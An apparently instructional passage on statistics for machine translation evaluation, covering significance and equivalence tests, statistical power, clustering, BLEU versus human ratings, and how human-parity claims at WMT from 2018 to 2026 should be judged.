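After collecting the ratings, an evaluator can test whether the human and machine translations differ in quality, or whether any difference is too small to matter. Hassan and colleagues tested for a difference, found none and claimed parity. Showing that any difference was too small to matter would have been much stronger evidence.

### Tests for a difference

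WMT long used the Wilcoxon rank-sum test for direct assessment scores. In effect, the test compares every score of one entrant with every score of the other. Suppose a human translation receives scores of 90, 80 and 70, and a system receives 85, 60 and 50. The human score is higher in 7 of the 9 possible pairs. If the two were equally good, a split at least this uneven would still occur 40 per cent of the time, so these six scores do not show that either is better. With thousands of scores, even a slight imbalance is statistically significant.

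The test does not account for the size of the score differences. A system that is slightly better on most segments but much worse on a few can win the test and still have the lower average, so the evaluator should check that the winner also has the higher average. In 2025 WMT switched to the signed-rank test, which uses the difference between two entrants' scores on the same segment.

The usual test for pairwise choices is the sign test. The evaluator excludes ties and calculates how often a fair coin would produce a split at least as uneven as the one observed. In Toral's English–German comparison, translators preferred the human translation in 222 of the 432 choices that were not ties (p = 0.6), and non-translators preferred it in 332 of 715 (p = 0.06).

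WMT forms its clusters by testing every pair of entrants. *DEEP* (2026), which describes a platform for comparing systems, instead sorts the systems by score, tests only neighbours, and starts a new cluster whenever a system is significantly worse than the one just above it. Suppose a human translation with few ratings comes first, followed by systems S and T, which have many. If S shares the human translation's cluster and significantly beats T, this rule places the human translation above T without comparing the two. Such cases become more likely when entrants have different numbers of ratings, as they do with the dynamic sampling that WMT planned for 2026.

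Under either rule, entrants in the same cluster can have very different scores. If five entrants are spaced 1 point apart and the test can only detect gaps of 2 points or more, all five share a cluster, although the first leads the last by 4 points.

### What "not significant" leaves open

Toral concluded from the two English–German results that the system had reached human parity. But the 95 per cent confidence interval for the share of decided choices favouring the human translation runs from 47 to 56 per cent for the translators and from 43 to 50 per cent for the non-translators. The non-translators' result is compatible with both near equality and a preference for the system in 57 per cent of decided choices.

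The value of a non-significant result depends on the power of the test, the probability that it detects a difference of a given size if one exists. Researchers rarely calculate power. *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (2020) examined 97 human evaluations in papers from a 2019 language technology conference. Only 24 per cent reported any significance test, and it found only one power analysis. *Repairing the Cracked Foundation* (2022) cites a median of 100 texts per human evaluation of generated text and warns that most such studies are too small to detect small differences.

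Graham, Haddow and Koehn (2020) calculated the power of the rank-sum test for parity studies in *Statistical Power and Translationese in Machine Translation Evaluation*. They measured the difference between two entrants as the probability that a translation by the better one gets the lower score, so 0.5 means the two are equal. The next table gives some of their results. Its second column gives the difference in points, a rough conversion that assumes normally distributed scores with a standard deviation of 25.

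| Probability that the better entrant scores lower | Gap in points | Power, n = 55 | Power, n = 385 | Power, n = 1,485 | Power, n = 2,970 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 9.0 | 44% | >99% | >99% | >99% |
| 0.44 | 5.3 | 19% | 82% | >99% | >99% |
| 0.47 | 2.7 | 8% | 30% | 81% | 98% |
| 0.49 | 0.9 | 6% | 8% | 16% | 27% |

By convention, researchers aim for a power of at least 80 per cent. Graham and colleagues set a minimum of about 385 distinct translations, because the gap between the human translation and one version of Microsoft's system was about 0.44 in the original ratings. That minimum is often too low for a parity test today. With 385 translations, a test would miss a gap of 2.7 points 70 per cent of the time, and it would need about 1,500 to detect the gap reliably.

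The row for 0.47 also shows why whole-document ratings are risky. Läubli and colleagues used 55 documents in 2018, and a test on that many would detect such a gap only 8 per cent of the time. This does not undermine their main finding, since they did detect a significant preference for the human translation, but a tie in a study of that size would have been very weak evidence that the translations were equally good.

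### Counting segments instead of ratings

Hassan and colleagues reported at least 1,827 ratings per entrant. After removing the control items, Graham and colleagues found about 1,629, covering only 181 distinct segments, 92 of which were originally Chinese. Each segment had nine ratings per entrant. Graham and colleagues therefore recommend reporting the number of distinct translations (n) and the number of ratings (N), and using n as the sample size.

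Repeated ratings reduce only the noise from raters. Suppose the true difference between human and machine varies from segment to segment with a standard deviation of 15 points, and rating noise has a standard deviation of 20. The combined standard deviation is 25, because the variances add (225 + 400 = 625). With 92 segments and nine ratings of each, the standard error of the average difference is √(225/92 + 400/828) = 1.7 points. An evaluator who treated the 828 ratings as independent would get 25/√828 = 0.9, about half the correct value. The simplest remedy is to average the ratings of each segment and test the 92 averages.

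### The rerun of the Microsoft evaluation

Graham and colleagues then re-evaluated Microsoft's published translations, using a larger sample and only texts originally written in Chinese. Crowd workers saw the segments in their original order, scored each from 0 to 100, and then scored the whole document. Of 13,214 ratings, the team kept the 6,606 from workers who passed the quality controls.

| Entrant | Segment score | Distinct segments | Document score | Distinct documents |
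|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human translation | 80.3 | 902 | 78.9 | 114 |
| Post-edited Google output | 76.6 | 904 | 77.5 | 107 |
| Microsoft (Combo-6) | 76.5 | 863 | 76.0 | 106 |

On segments, the human translation scored significantly higher than the other two translations and led Microsoft's system by 3.8 points. On documents, the same workers judged the same translations and put the three in the same order, but the lead over Microsoft's system was 2.9 points and no difference was significant. The team had expected this and ran the document test as a demonstration. An evaluator with only the document scores could have claimed parity under Microsoft's definition.

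Crowd workers tend to rate machine output more favorably than professionals do, so the choice of raters probably did not cause the human translations' lead. Graham and colleagues limit their conclusion to this system and the WMT 2017 news texts.

They consider the tie between Microsoft's system and the post-edited translation legitimate because the segment sample was large enough, but add that matching corrected machine output is not human parity. The tie still calls for some caution, since adequate power to detect a 5-point gap does not rule out a 2-point gap.

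### A checklist for planning

An earlier version of the study, Graham, Haddow and Koehn (2019), *Translationese in Machine Translation Evaluation*, ends with nine points for planning or reviewing an evaluation:

1. Avoid source texts that are themselves translations from the target language.
2. Make sure that raters agree well, or use a method known to give repeatable results, such as direct assessment.
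3. Draw only conclusions that the context shown to raters allows. Sentence ratings do not support claims about documents.
4. Limit conclusions to the language pairs tested.
5. Limit conclusions to the type of text tested.
6. Plan the number of distinct translations for a power of at least 80 per cent, report it, and use it as the sample size.
7. Report the number of ratings as well.
8. Compare systems by a meaningful overall statistic.
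9. Form clusters with a standard significance test.

The list omits the quality of the human translation and the expertise of the raters, both of which later studies found to be decisive. It also requires no equivalence margin, so a tie in a sufficiently powerful test is enough to claim parity.

### What system averages hide

Graham and colleagues' *Assessing Human-Parity in Machine Translation on the Segment Level* found 12 bad failures behind the English–Russian tie at WMT 2019. It also examined two language pairs in which Facebook's system had beaten the human translation. The next table, based on 87,211 ratings, shows how many of the 540 segments per language pair had one translation averaging below 50 and the other above.

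| Language pair | WMT 2019 result | Only the system below 50 | Only the human below 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| English–Russian | Tie | 12 | 0 |
| English–German | System better | 2 | 3 |
| German–English | System better | 7 | 6 |

For English to Russian, the human and machine translations tied on average, but the machine was clearly less reliable. All 12 failures were in the machine translations. If failures were equally likely on either side, all 12 would fall on the same side in only about one in 2,000 samples. The human translator may still fail occasionally, since finding no failures in 540 segments is compatible with a failure rate of up to about one in 180.

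For the two German pairs, failures were rare and evenly divided between the system and the human translators. In a weather report, the system translated "trough" with the German word for a feeding trough (40.9 points). A human translator put a future announcement into the present tense (49.5 points). The system's higher averages seem to come from slightly better scores on many good translations, not from fewer bad ones.

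Some of these counts could easily change. All three failed human translations from English to German scored between 46 and 50, so a threshold of 45 would have removed them. In one German–English case, a human translator wrote that Elon Musk planned to take Tesla "off the stock exchange" and received 7.3 points, while the system wrote "off the stock market" and received 96.0. Graham and colleagues attribute the low score to the choice of term, but both versions are understandable, and a rating error seems at least as likely. Evaluators who count failures should therefore read each one.

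### How an equivalence test works

To support a claim of equality, the evaluator first declares an equivalence margin, Δ, the largest difference that would count as negligible. The standard method is two one-sided tests. The first tests the hypothesis that the system is worse than the human translation by Δ or more, and the second tests the hypothesis that it is better by Δ or more. If the evaluator can reject both hypotheses, they can conclude that the difference lies within the margin.

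Let d be the system's average minus the human average, and SE the standard error of d. With a large sample and a 5 per cent level for each test, the evaluator may claim equivalence if

(d + Δ) / SE > 1.645 and (Δ − d) / SE > 1.645

This is the same as checking that the 90 per cent confidence interval, d ± 1.645 × SE, lies entirely between −Δ and Δ. The interval is 90 per cent rather than 95 because each of the two tests leaves 5 per cent on one side.

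Suppose the margin is 2 points and the system scores 1 point below the human translation (d = −1.0). In a small study with a standard error of 1.5, an ordinary test gives −1.0/1.5 = −0.67, which is far from significant (p = 0.50) and so counts as parity under Microsoft's definition. But the first equivalence test gives (−1.0 + 2)/1.5 = 0.67, well below the required 1.645, and the 90 per cent interval runs from −3.5 to 1.5. The system could be more than 3 points worse, so the study is inconclusive.

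In a larger study, the difference is the same but the standard error is 0.5. The ordinary test statistic is now −2.0, which is significant (p = 0.046), so there would be no parity under Microsoft's definition. The equivalence test statistics are 2.0 and 6.0, and both tests succeed. The interval runs from −1.8 to −0.2, entirely within the margin, so the human translation is better, but by less than the evaluator had decided would matter.

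The table adds two simpler cases with the same margin.

| Difference | Standard error | p, ordinary test | 90% interval | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1.0 | 1.5 | 0.50 | −3.5 to 1.5 | Inconclusive |
| −1.0 | 0.5 | 0.046 | −1.8 to −0.2 | Human better, by a negligible amount |
| −0.3 | 0.5 | 0.55 | −1.1 to 0.5 | Equivalent, no difference detected |
| −4.0 | 1.0 | <0.001 | −5.6 to −2.4 | Human better by more than the margin |

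If the claim is only that the system is at least as good as the human translation, the first of the two tests is enough. Statisticians call this a non-inferiority test.

Showing equivalence takes large samples. If the score differences on individual segments have a standard deviation of 25 points, the first study above needs about 280 segments and the second 2,500. For an 80 per cent chance of showing equivalence within 2 points, an evaluator needs about 1,340 segments if the two translations are exactly equal, and about 3,870 if the system is 1 point worse. At WMT 2025, entrants typically received about 400 ratings per language pair, two for each of about 200 segments. With that many segments, the 90 per cent interval extends almost 3 points either way, so even identical averages would not show equivalence within 2 points. Showing the translations side by side can reduce the spread of the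 differences, and so the number of segments needed.

With an equivalence test, a small sample no longer helps a parity claim, but careless rating still can. Raters who overlook most errors give both translations similar scores, and with enough such ratings the interval for the difference will be narrow and close to zero. One safeguard is to include a third translation known to be slightly worse, such as a copy of the human translation with a few realistic errors added. If the raters do not score it lower, they would probably have missed a real difference between human and machine too.

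### Justifying the margin

On a 100-point scale, a margin of 2 points can allow 25 segments with major errors in a manual of 1,000 segments. In the ESA tutorial, a translation with a major error should get 20 points. If one segment in 40 has a major error and the rest are perfect, the system's average falls by 80/40 = 2 points. A travel site may accept this, but a manufacturer of medical devices should not. For texts like device manuals, the evaluator can set a second margin for the share of segments with a major error.

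The difference in scores between two human translations can also guide the choice of margin, provided that both translations are good. In the Microsoft evaluation, the new human translation scored 68.5 and the original WMT reference 62.1. With a margin based on this 6.4-point gap, a system could reach parity by matching a reference with known errors. An evaluator who commissions two careful translations can measure the gap between them and choose a margin well below it.

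A limited budget is a poor justification for a wide margin. Wei and colleagues calculated the smallest difference that Microsoft's evaluations could reliably detect in each of ten language pairs. It ranged from 1.0 points (English to Portuguese) to 4.4 points (English to Swedish). They recommend planning an evaluation so that any difference too small to detect is also too small to matter in practice. An evaluator who can't afford this should report an inconclusive result rather than widen the margin until the data support equality.

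Whatever the reason for choosing a margin, the evaluator should publish it before collecting ratings and publish the confidence interval afterwards. Readers who need a stricter margin can then apply their own to the interval.

### Documents and raters as sources of dependence

Segments from one document are weaker evidence than the same number from different documents, which the formulas so far do not account for. If each document has m segments and the score differences within a document have correlation ρ, the variance of the average is multiplied by 1 + (m − 1)ρ.

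Suppose a test set has 500 segments, 10 from each of 50 documents, and ρ = 0.1. The factor is 1.9, so the sample gives about as much information as 263 independent segments, and the standard error rises from 1.1 to 1.5 points. A gap of 2.5 points would appear significant without the correction (p = 0.03) but not with it (p = 0.10). Omitting the correction can also produce a false finding of equivalence, because it makes the interval too narrow.

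Scores by one rater are also related, since a rater who dislikes literal translations will give them lower scores throughout. In Toral's English–German study, one translator preferred the human translation in 54.7 per cent of choices that were not ties, and the other in 48.5 per cent. The sign test treated their 432 choices as independent, but adding a third translator could have moved the result either way.

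An evaluator can allow for dependence within documents by resampling whole documents when calculating the interval, or by first averaging the differences within each document. A statistical model can also include variation between raters, but it needs more than two or three raters to estimate how much raters in general differ. With only two or three, the conclusion applies only to those raters.

### Many systems against one human translation

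When an evaluator tests many systems, some may appear by chance to beat the human translation. In 20 independent tests at the 5 per cent level, the probability of at least one false positive is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64 per cent.

At WMT, the tests are not independent because every system is compared with the same scores for the human translation. If 18 systems were all exactly as good as the human translation, the chance that at least one would significantly beat it is about 20 per cent, compared with 37 per cent for independent tests. But the false wins tend to occur together, because a human translation that happens to get low scores loses to several systems at once. Several "super-human" systems in one language pair are therefore not independent evidence that machines have surpassed the human translation.

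Most systems are worse than the human translation, so it is more realistic to assume that only three systems per language pair are equal to it. The chance of a false win is then about 6 per cent in one pair, but the chance of at least one false win across 15 pairs is about 62 per cent. Kanojia and colleagues report that the human evaluation at WMT 2026 had 23 campaigns and 48 systems. A few isolated wins over a human translation would therefore not be surprising, even if no system were better.

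The usual remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance level by the number of tests. With 18 systems, a win would need p < 0.05/18 ≈ 0.0028. *Repairing the Cracked Foundation* notes that researchers do not always make such a correction. The Bonferroni correction is appropriate for claims that a system is better than the human translation, but not for claims of parity based on "no significant difference", because a stricter threshold makes that result easier to get.

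Looking at the results while ratings are still coming in has a similar effect, since each look is another chance of a false positive. Wei and colleagues recommend planning three looks in advance, with a significance threshold of 0.0221 at each. To save money, they also suggest stopping when p is above 0.5, because a significant result is then unlikely. This works for choosing between two systems, but it ends the test early in the cases that someone could mistake for parity.

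Picking the top-scoring system also exaggerates its lead. If 18 systems are equally good and each average has an independent random error of 1.25 points, the top-scoring one will on average score 2.3 points above its true quality. If a system appears super-human, the evaluator should therefore test it again, alone against the human translator, on new texts and with new ratings.

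## What to conclude when human ratings and BLEU disagree

Many studies of machine translation report both BLEU scores and human ratings, and the two sometimes rank translations differently, as they did for Google's service in Microsoft's 2018 evaluation. The human ratings are usually better evidence, but they can be wrong, so an evaluator should find out why the two disagree before drawing a conclusion.

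### Back-translation: better ratings without better BLEU

Back-translation lets developers train a system on text that exists only in the target language. To build an English–German system, they have another system translate millions of German sentences into English, then add the resulting pairs to the training data. Each pair matches a machine-translated English sentence with the original sentence by a German author.

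By 2019, researchers had noticed that back-translation raised BLEU mainly on test sentences that were themselves translations, so it seemed possible that it might not help with original texts at all. *On The Evaluation of Machine Translation Systems Trained With Back-Translation* (Edunov, Ott and colleagues, 2019) tested this in four translation directions. For each direction, the team compared a system trained only on existing translations with one also trained on back-translated text, using 500 sentences originally written in the source language and 500 that someone had translated into it. Three professional translators compared each output with the source and scored it from 1 to 100. The table shows how far the back-translation system led in BLEU and in the average z-score of the translators' ratings.

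| Direction | BLEU, original sources | Raters, original sources | BLEU, translated sources | Raters, translated sources |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English–German | −1.4 | +0.13 | +7.6 | +0.11 |
| German–English | −1.7 | +0.10 | +5.7 | +0.07 |
| English–Russian | +0.6 | +0.31 | +10.1 | +0.10 |
| Russian–English | −2.6 | +0.25 | +8.5 | +0.09 |

The raters significantly preferred the back-translation system in all eight comparisons, and their preference was stronger on original sources than on translated ones. BLEU showed large gains for that system only on translated sources. On original sources, the other system had the higher BLEU score in three of the four directions.

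One possible reason was that back-translation had prepared the system for translated input, since the source half of its extra training data was machine output. To test this, the team had people translate the references for the original sources back into the source language, then gave these versions to the systems trained with and without back-translation. For English to German, BLEU rose by 6.0 points without back-translation and by 6.9 with it, so translated input helped both systems about equally.

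Edunov and colleagues attribute the disagreement to the references. When the source is an original text, the reference is a translation and contains translationese. When the source is a translation, the reference is the original text in the target language. The back-translation system had learned from such texts and produced more natural wording, but that wording does not raise its BLEU score when the reference is a translation.

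The team also scored the outputs against a second reference, made by translating the translated sources back into their original language. With the same outputs and human ratings, replacing the original text with this reference cut the back-translation system's lead from 7.6 to 2.3 BLEU for English to German and from 10.1 to 0.9 for English to Russian. In the other two directions, the system fell behind.

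Other evidence supports the claim about naturalness. The team trained one language model on each English–German system's output and measured perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts a text better. The two models had almost the same perplexity on translated German (37.2 without back-translation and 36.8 with it), but on original German the model trained on back-translation output had lower perplexity (57.4, compared with 82.2). Native speakers who compared outputs without seeing the source also found the back-translation system more fluent, by 50 choices to 33 for English to German, 28 to 16 for German to English and 37 to 21 for English to Russian. The team reports these differences as significant, but a two-sided sign test gives p-values of about 0.08, 0.10 and 0.05, so the evidence is convincing mainly because all three comparisons favor the same system.

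The translators also scored the English–German outputs against a reference, to check whether the type of rating mattered. These scores correlated at 0.90 with the source-based ones, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 0.55 to 0.98, a width typical of about eight data points. The two kinds of rating probably agree about large differences, but the result is too imprecise to show that they would also agree when a human translation and a system are nearly equal in quality.

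If no human evaluation is possible, Edunov and colleagues recommend reporting a language model's perplexity beside BLEU. This can reveal a difference in fluency, but a fluent mistranslation also has low perplexity.

### Rewording the references

If translated references cause the problem, different references should reduce it. Freitag, Grangier and Caswell (2020), in *BLEU might be Guilty but References are not Innocent*, had linguists reword the German references from WMT 2019 as much as possible without changing the meaning. For example, a headline in which the bells of St. Martin's fall silent as churches in Harlem struggle became one in which the problems of Harlem's churches silence the bells.

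The team first scored three systems that differed in how natural their output was.

| System | Raters, 0–100 | BLEU, official reference | BLEU, reworded reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 84.5 | 39.4 | 12.5 |
| With automatic post-editing | 86.1 | 34.6 | 12.7 |
| With back-translation | 87.8 | 37.9 | 12.9 |

BLEU gave the highest score to the system that raters liked least when it used the official reference, but it matched the raters' order when it used the reworded one. Differences of 0.2 points would be too small to trust on their own, but BLEU also agreed more with raters on the 22 systems in the WMT competition when it used the reworded reference. Kendall's τ between the two rankings, which is 1 when they order every pair the same way, rose from 0.72 to 0.79. Facebook's system, which WMT's raters had placed first, came sixth of the top seven with the official reference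 and first with the reworded one.

The matching word sequences explain the change. Facebook's output shared the four-token sequence ", sagte er ." (", he said.") with ordinary references 28 times, more often than any other. With reworded references, the most frequent matches were phrases with specific content, such as "Wheeling, West Virginia", which matched three times.

Adding ordinary references did not have the same effect. Two together gave a τ of 0.75, slightly less than the better one gave alone (0.76). An evaluator who suspects that the reference's style caused a disagreement should therefore order a reworded reference rather than another ordinary one. The rewording has to be thorough, because in a first trial with milder instructions the linguists made few changes and the scores hardly changed.

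### How often BLEU picks the better system

*Tangled up in BLEU* (Mathur, Baldwin and Cohn, 2020) showed that a few very weak systems can produce much of the high correlation with human ratings that BLEU's defenders often cite. Across 22 English–German systems at WMT 2019, the correlation was 0.97, but it fell to 0.81 without the two worst. For English to Kazakh, it fell from 0.85 to 0.58. One metric that used no reference did little more than identify the bad English–German systems, since its correlation dropped from 0.92 to −0.01 without them.

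To find outliers, the evaluator divides each system's distance from the median human score by 1.483 times the median of all such distances, and removes any system with a result above 2.5. Suppose five systems score 40, 70, 72, 74 and 76. The median is 72 and the median distance is 2, so the first system's result is 32/2.97 = 10.8 and the evaluator removes it. The others are all below 1.4. In a parity test, only the systems close to the human translation matter, so a correlation between BLEU and human scores that depends on the weak systems is irrelevant.

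Mathur and colleagues compared BLEU differences with human ratings for pairs of systems. In half the pairs with no significant BLEU difference, raters still found a significant difference. In more than half the pairs with a significant BLEU difference of less than 3 points, raters found no significant difference. Even when the BLEU difference was 3 to 5 points, about a quarter of the pairs were of similar quality.

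*To Ship or Not to Ship* gives the largest count of how often metric scores and human ratings favour the same system. It compares BLEU with chrF and COMET, a learned metric, on pairs of systems from Microsoft's evaluations. The table shows how often each metric gave the higher score to the system with the higher average human rating. Guessing would pick that system 50 per cent of the time.

| System pairs | Number | BLEU | chrF | COMET |
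|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 3,344 | 74.6% | 75.6% | 83.4% |
| Raters' difference significant (p < 0.05) | 1,717 | 88.2% | 89.5% | 96.5% |
| p between 0.05 and 0.001 | 541 | 74.3% | 75.0% | 90.6% |
| p below 0.001 | 1,176 | 94.6% | 96.2% | 99.2% |

These figures look better for BLEU than those of Mathur and colleagues because they count only whether the system raters preferred had the higher BLEU score, and all rows but the first leave out pairs that raters could not separate. Even among the 1,717 pairs that raters could separate, the worse system had the higher BLEU score in 203, by a median of 1.3 points. Researchers have often accepted a difference of that size as proof of progress.

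Microsoft's developers had also used BLEU to decide which new models to send to raters. BLEU agreed with raters in 99.4 per cent of 161 comparisons between Microsoft's own older and newer models, but in 90.7 per cent of 246 comparisons with other companies' systems. COMET agreed with raters about 98 per cent of the time in both groups. BLEU's agreement was probably higher for Microsoft's own models because the developers never sent raters the models with lower BLEU scores, some of which the raters might have preferred. A developer's record of agreement between BLEU and human ratings can therefore be misleading.

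All these figures compare one machine translation system with another, so they probably overstate BLEU's reliability in a parity test.

### TransAgents: a low score and satisfied readers

Human ratings and BLEU disagree in an extreme way in a study of literary translation. In *(Perhaps) Beyond Human Translation*, Wu, Xu and colleagues (2024) built TransAgents, a program in which copies of GPT-4 Turbo act as the staff of a translation company. Editors write a glossary and a style guide, then a translator, a localisation specialist and a proofreader work through each chapter. On 240 chapters of Chinese web novels, TransAgents scored 25.0 BLEU against two references, while GPT-4 Turbo alone scored 47.8.

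American readers nevertheless chose TransAgents over GPT-4 Turbo in 55.6 per cent of comparisons and over the human reference in 52.1 per cent. They compared passages of about 150 words, in order, and each result was the majority choice of at least five people. GPT-4, used as a judge with access to the source, chose TransAgents over the reference 66.2 per cent of the time.

Wu and colleagues attribute the low BLEU score to references with too little variety. That is plausible, but omitted sentences or invented details could also lower the score, and their readers could not have noticed these because they never saw the Chinese text. The system's translations of short texts give some reason for concern. It translated "Adapt the old, accommodate the new to solve issue" into polished Chinese that means roughly "Inheritance and innovation are equally important to meet contemporary challenges".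 Such a change would lower BLEU but might still please a reader.

The preference is also weak. Agreement between readers was low (κ = 0.17 for the comparison with the reference), and the preference varied by genre, from 67.7 per cent for video game stories to 37.0 per cent for science fiction. GPT-4's judgments are not independent evidence, because the model comes from the same family as the system. The study supports the claim that readers enjoyed these translations about as much as one human version, but not a claim of parity.

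### Learned metrics at WMT 2025

Unlike BLEU, learned metrics do not depend on exact wording, but they can still overrate a system. At WMT 2025, Shy-hunyuan-MT led the automatic ranking in all but one language pair, but Kocmi and colleagues report that human raters placed it considerably below the best systems.

For most language pairs, the WMT25 organisers built the automatic ranking by combining three learned metrics with scores from two language models acting as judges (Kocmi, Avramidis and colleagues, 2025, *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems*). The next table compares Shy-hunyuan-MT with Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best system overall in the human evaluation. Higher is better in every row except the last.

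| Measure | Shy, Czech | Gemini, Czech | Shy, Egyptian Arabic | Gemini, Egyptian Arabic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CometKiwi-XL | 0.658 | 0.633 | 0.658 | 0.552 |
| XCOMET-XL | 0.639 | 0.574 | 0.388 | 0.267 |
| MetricX-24 | −5.5 | −6.2 | −5.7 | −7.6 |
| GPT-4.1 as judge | 89.4 | 91.5 | 75.0 | 84.5 |
| Command A as judge | 83.7 | 83.8 | 76.3 | 79.5 |
| Automatic rank | 1 | 2 | 1 | 8 |

All three learned metrics favoured Shy-hunyuan-MT in both languages, while both judges favoured Gemini. An evaluator could have seen this split before any human rated a segment. For Arabic, the learned metrics may also have failed to penalise translations in Modern Standard Arabic, which raters scored zero.

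The organisers warn that some developers had optimised their systems for the metrics used in the ranking, either in training or when choosing between finished translations. They do not name the teams. Shy-hunyuan-MT's developers reported preference tuning, which trains a model to favour translations with better scores, but the organisers' summary does not specify where the scores came from.

Optimising a system for a metric can raise its score more than its quality, as a simple model shows. Suppose a metric's score is the true quality of a translation plus an independent error. Among a system's candidate translations of one sentence, quality has a standard deviation of 3 points and the error 4, so the score's standard deviation is √(9 + 16) = 5. If the system generates 16 candidates and keeps the one with the highest score, that score will be about 1.77 standard deviations, or 8.8 points,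 above average. Only 9/25 of that gain (3.2 points) is quality, and the remaining 5.6 points are error in the system's favour. A rival that is 5 points better on average but does no such selection is still 1.8 points better in quality, yet it scores 3.8 points lower on the metric.

Training on the metric can have a larger effect, because the system learns to produce whatever the metric overrates. Averaging several learned metrics removes only part of the problem. Kocmi and colleagues note that these metrics' scores are highly correlated, so a translation that one metric overrates may also score too highly on the others. Some teams had also used one of the judging methods as a training signal.

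For English to Bhojpuri, the organisers used only a version of chrF, because nobody had established that the learned metrics work for that language. Shy-hunyuan-MT came 21st of 35 systems. This fits the explanation, but the system may also be worse at Bhojpuri.

### Human annotators ranked alongside metrics

Researchers usually judge a metric by how well it agrees with human ratings, without checking how well another human would agree with them. In *Has Machine Translation Evaluation Achieved Human Parity?*, Proietti, Perrella and Navigli (2025) added human annotators to the comparison. The best metrics often ranked level with or above the annotators, but Proietti and colleagues urge caution about calling this parity.

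One reason for caution is that the comparison ranks evaluators by their agreement with a particular set of ratings. If a text contains ten serious errors and the raters who set the standard notice five, a metric trained on similar ratings may detect the same five and agree with them perfectly. A specialist who finds all ten will agree less and rank lower, despite being right. Individual annotators are also inconsistent, while a metric always gives the same score to the same input, which can raise its agreement without making it better at finding errors. WMT 2025 also showed that a metric that agrees well with people across many systems can still misjudge a system whose developers tuned it to that metric.

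### Correcting a metric with human ratings

An evaluator who can't afford many ratings can still use a biased metric if a human sample corrects it. Gao, Sicilia and Shi (2026), in *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?*, adapt a statistical method for this. People rate both translations on a random sample of segments, and the metric scores both on all segments. The estimated difference is

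D = λ × m₁ + (h − λ × m₂)

Here h is the average difference in human ratings on the rated segments, m₂ is the difference in metric scores on the same segments, and m₁ is that difference on the unrated ones. The weight λ determines how much the metric contributes.

Suppose raters score the human translation 3.0 points higher than the machine translation, while the metric scores it 2.0 points lower on the rated segments and 2.6 lower on the others. With λ = 0.5, the estimate is −1.3 + (3.0 + 1.0) = 2.7 points in favour of the human translation. The metric ranks the two translations in the wrong order, but its constant bias cancels out, so only the variation in its scores affects the result.

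When unrated segments far outnumber rated ones, the method reduces the human ratings needed by a fraction of about the square of the correlation between human and metric differences. A correlation of 0.5 saves about 25 per cent of the ratings, and one of 0.2 saves only 4 per cent. The method cannot correct raters' mistakes.

### Finding the cause of a disagreement

An evaluator should first check the BLEU calculation. If a missing line shifts the references, BLEU compares every later segment with the wrong sentence and the score drops sharply, while raters see nothing unusual. The evaluator should then test whether the differences in BLEU and in human ratings are statistically significant, because a small BLEU gap that may be due to chance does not conflict with a clear human preference. If the disagreement remains, the table gives the most useful check for each pattern.

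| Pattern | Likely causes | Check | Conclusion allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raters prefer the human translation, BLEU the system | The system's wording is closer to the reference, or the translator worked more freely | Score both against a reworded reference | The human translation is better if the ratings are sound, whatever BLEU shows |
| Raters prefer the system, BLEU the human translation | The system words things freely, or raters missed errors in fluent text | Bilingual professionals mark errors of meaning in both translations | The system is better only if its accuracy holds up |
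| Raters find no difference, BLEU finds a large one | The translations differ in style, or the human test is too small | Compare the confidence interval with the equivalence margin | Equivalent or inconclusive, depending on the interval |
| Raters find a difference, BLEU finds none | A few serious errors, or a difference in fluency | Read the segments with the largest rating gaps | The raters' result stands if the errors are real |
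| Learned metrics prefer the system, raters do not | Developers optimised for the metric, or raters missed some of its strengths | Ask which metrics the developers used, and compare with a different kind of metric | The raters' result stands, and the metric's lead is not evidence of quality |
| All metrics contradict the raters | Careless or unqualified raters, or a bias that the metrics share | New professionals rate a blind sample | None until the new ratings are complete |

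If the system loses its BLEU lead over the human translation when the reference is reworded, the original reference's wording probably caused the lead. If the system keeps its lead, the evaluator should look for mistakes in the human translation that raters may have overlooked.

### When the human ratings are at fault

When human ratings and automatic metrics disagree, the ratings are sometimes wrong. *To Ship or Not to Ship* notes that some automatic metrics were more accurate than the crowd workers who produced a WMT 2020 ranking that professionals later overturned.

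An evaluator can measure whether raters prefer literal translations. When Freitag and colleagues had raters score their reference translations, the reworded versions scored 3.5 and 5.9 points lower than the versions they came from. Part of that drop may reflect lost meaning, but the team suspects that raters also mark down sentences whose structure differs from the source. A penalty of even 2 points would hide a human translator's lead in many parity tests. To check for this penalty, an evaluator can have raters also score a reworded copy of the human translation. If the copy scores lower although experts find no new errors in it, the raters are rewarding literalness.

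Correct ratings can also lead to a wrong conclusion about human parity. Läubli and colleagues point out that raters at WMT 2018 reported badly formed reference translations, so they may have been right to rate the English–Czech system above the human reference.

If the human ratings turn out to be unreliable, BLEU may also be wrong. The evaluator needs new ratings, ideally from professionals who mark errors and do not know the first result. If there is no money for new ratings, the question of which translation is better remains unsettled.

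## Judging the published claims, from WMT 2018 to WMT 2026

Since Microsoft's claim, most results cited as human parity have come from WMT's yearly rankings. The organisers changed nearly every part of the evaluation between 2018 and 2026, so a system's win over the human translation means different things in different years.

| Year | Source texts | What raters saw | Raters | Method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
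| 2018 | News, partly translated | Isolated sentences | Not translators | Direct assessment |
| 2019 | Original news | One sentence at a time, in document order | Crowd workers and researchers | Direct assessment |
| 2024 | Original texts of several kinds | Paragraphs within a document | Professional annotators | ESA |
| 2025 | Original texts, many selected for difficulty | Paragraphs within a document | Professional annotators | ESA, or MQM for two language pairs |
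| 2026 | News, social media, speech, software and others | Documents, with videos or screenshots | 383 annotators for 16 language pairs | Contrastive ESA |

### English to Czech: the 2018 result and its follow-up

In the English-to-Czech task at WMT 2018, the human translation scored significantly lower than a system from Charles University in Prague and tied with the University of Edinburgh's system. Toral lists the first result as a claim of super-human performance and the second as a claim of human parity. The organisers warned readers not to treat these results as evidence of parity.

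That warning was justified, because translated source texts, missing context and raters who are not translators all tend to favour a system. The raters also complained of badly formed sentences in the human translation. The result shows only that the raters preferred the machine to one weak human translation.

Martin Popel and colleagues evaluated the Prague system again in 2020, this time with raters who took context into account and scored adequacy and fluency separately. The raters scored the system's translation significantly higher than a professional agency's on adequacy, but found the agency's more fluent.

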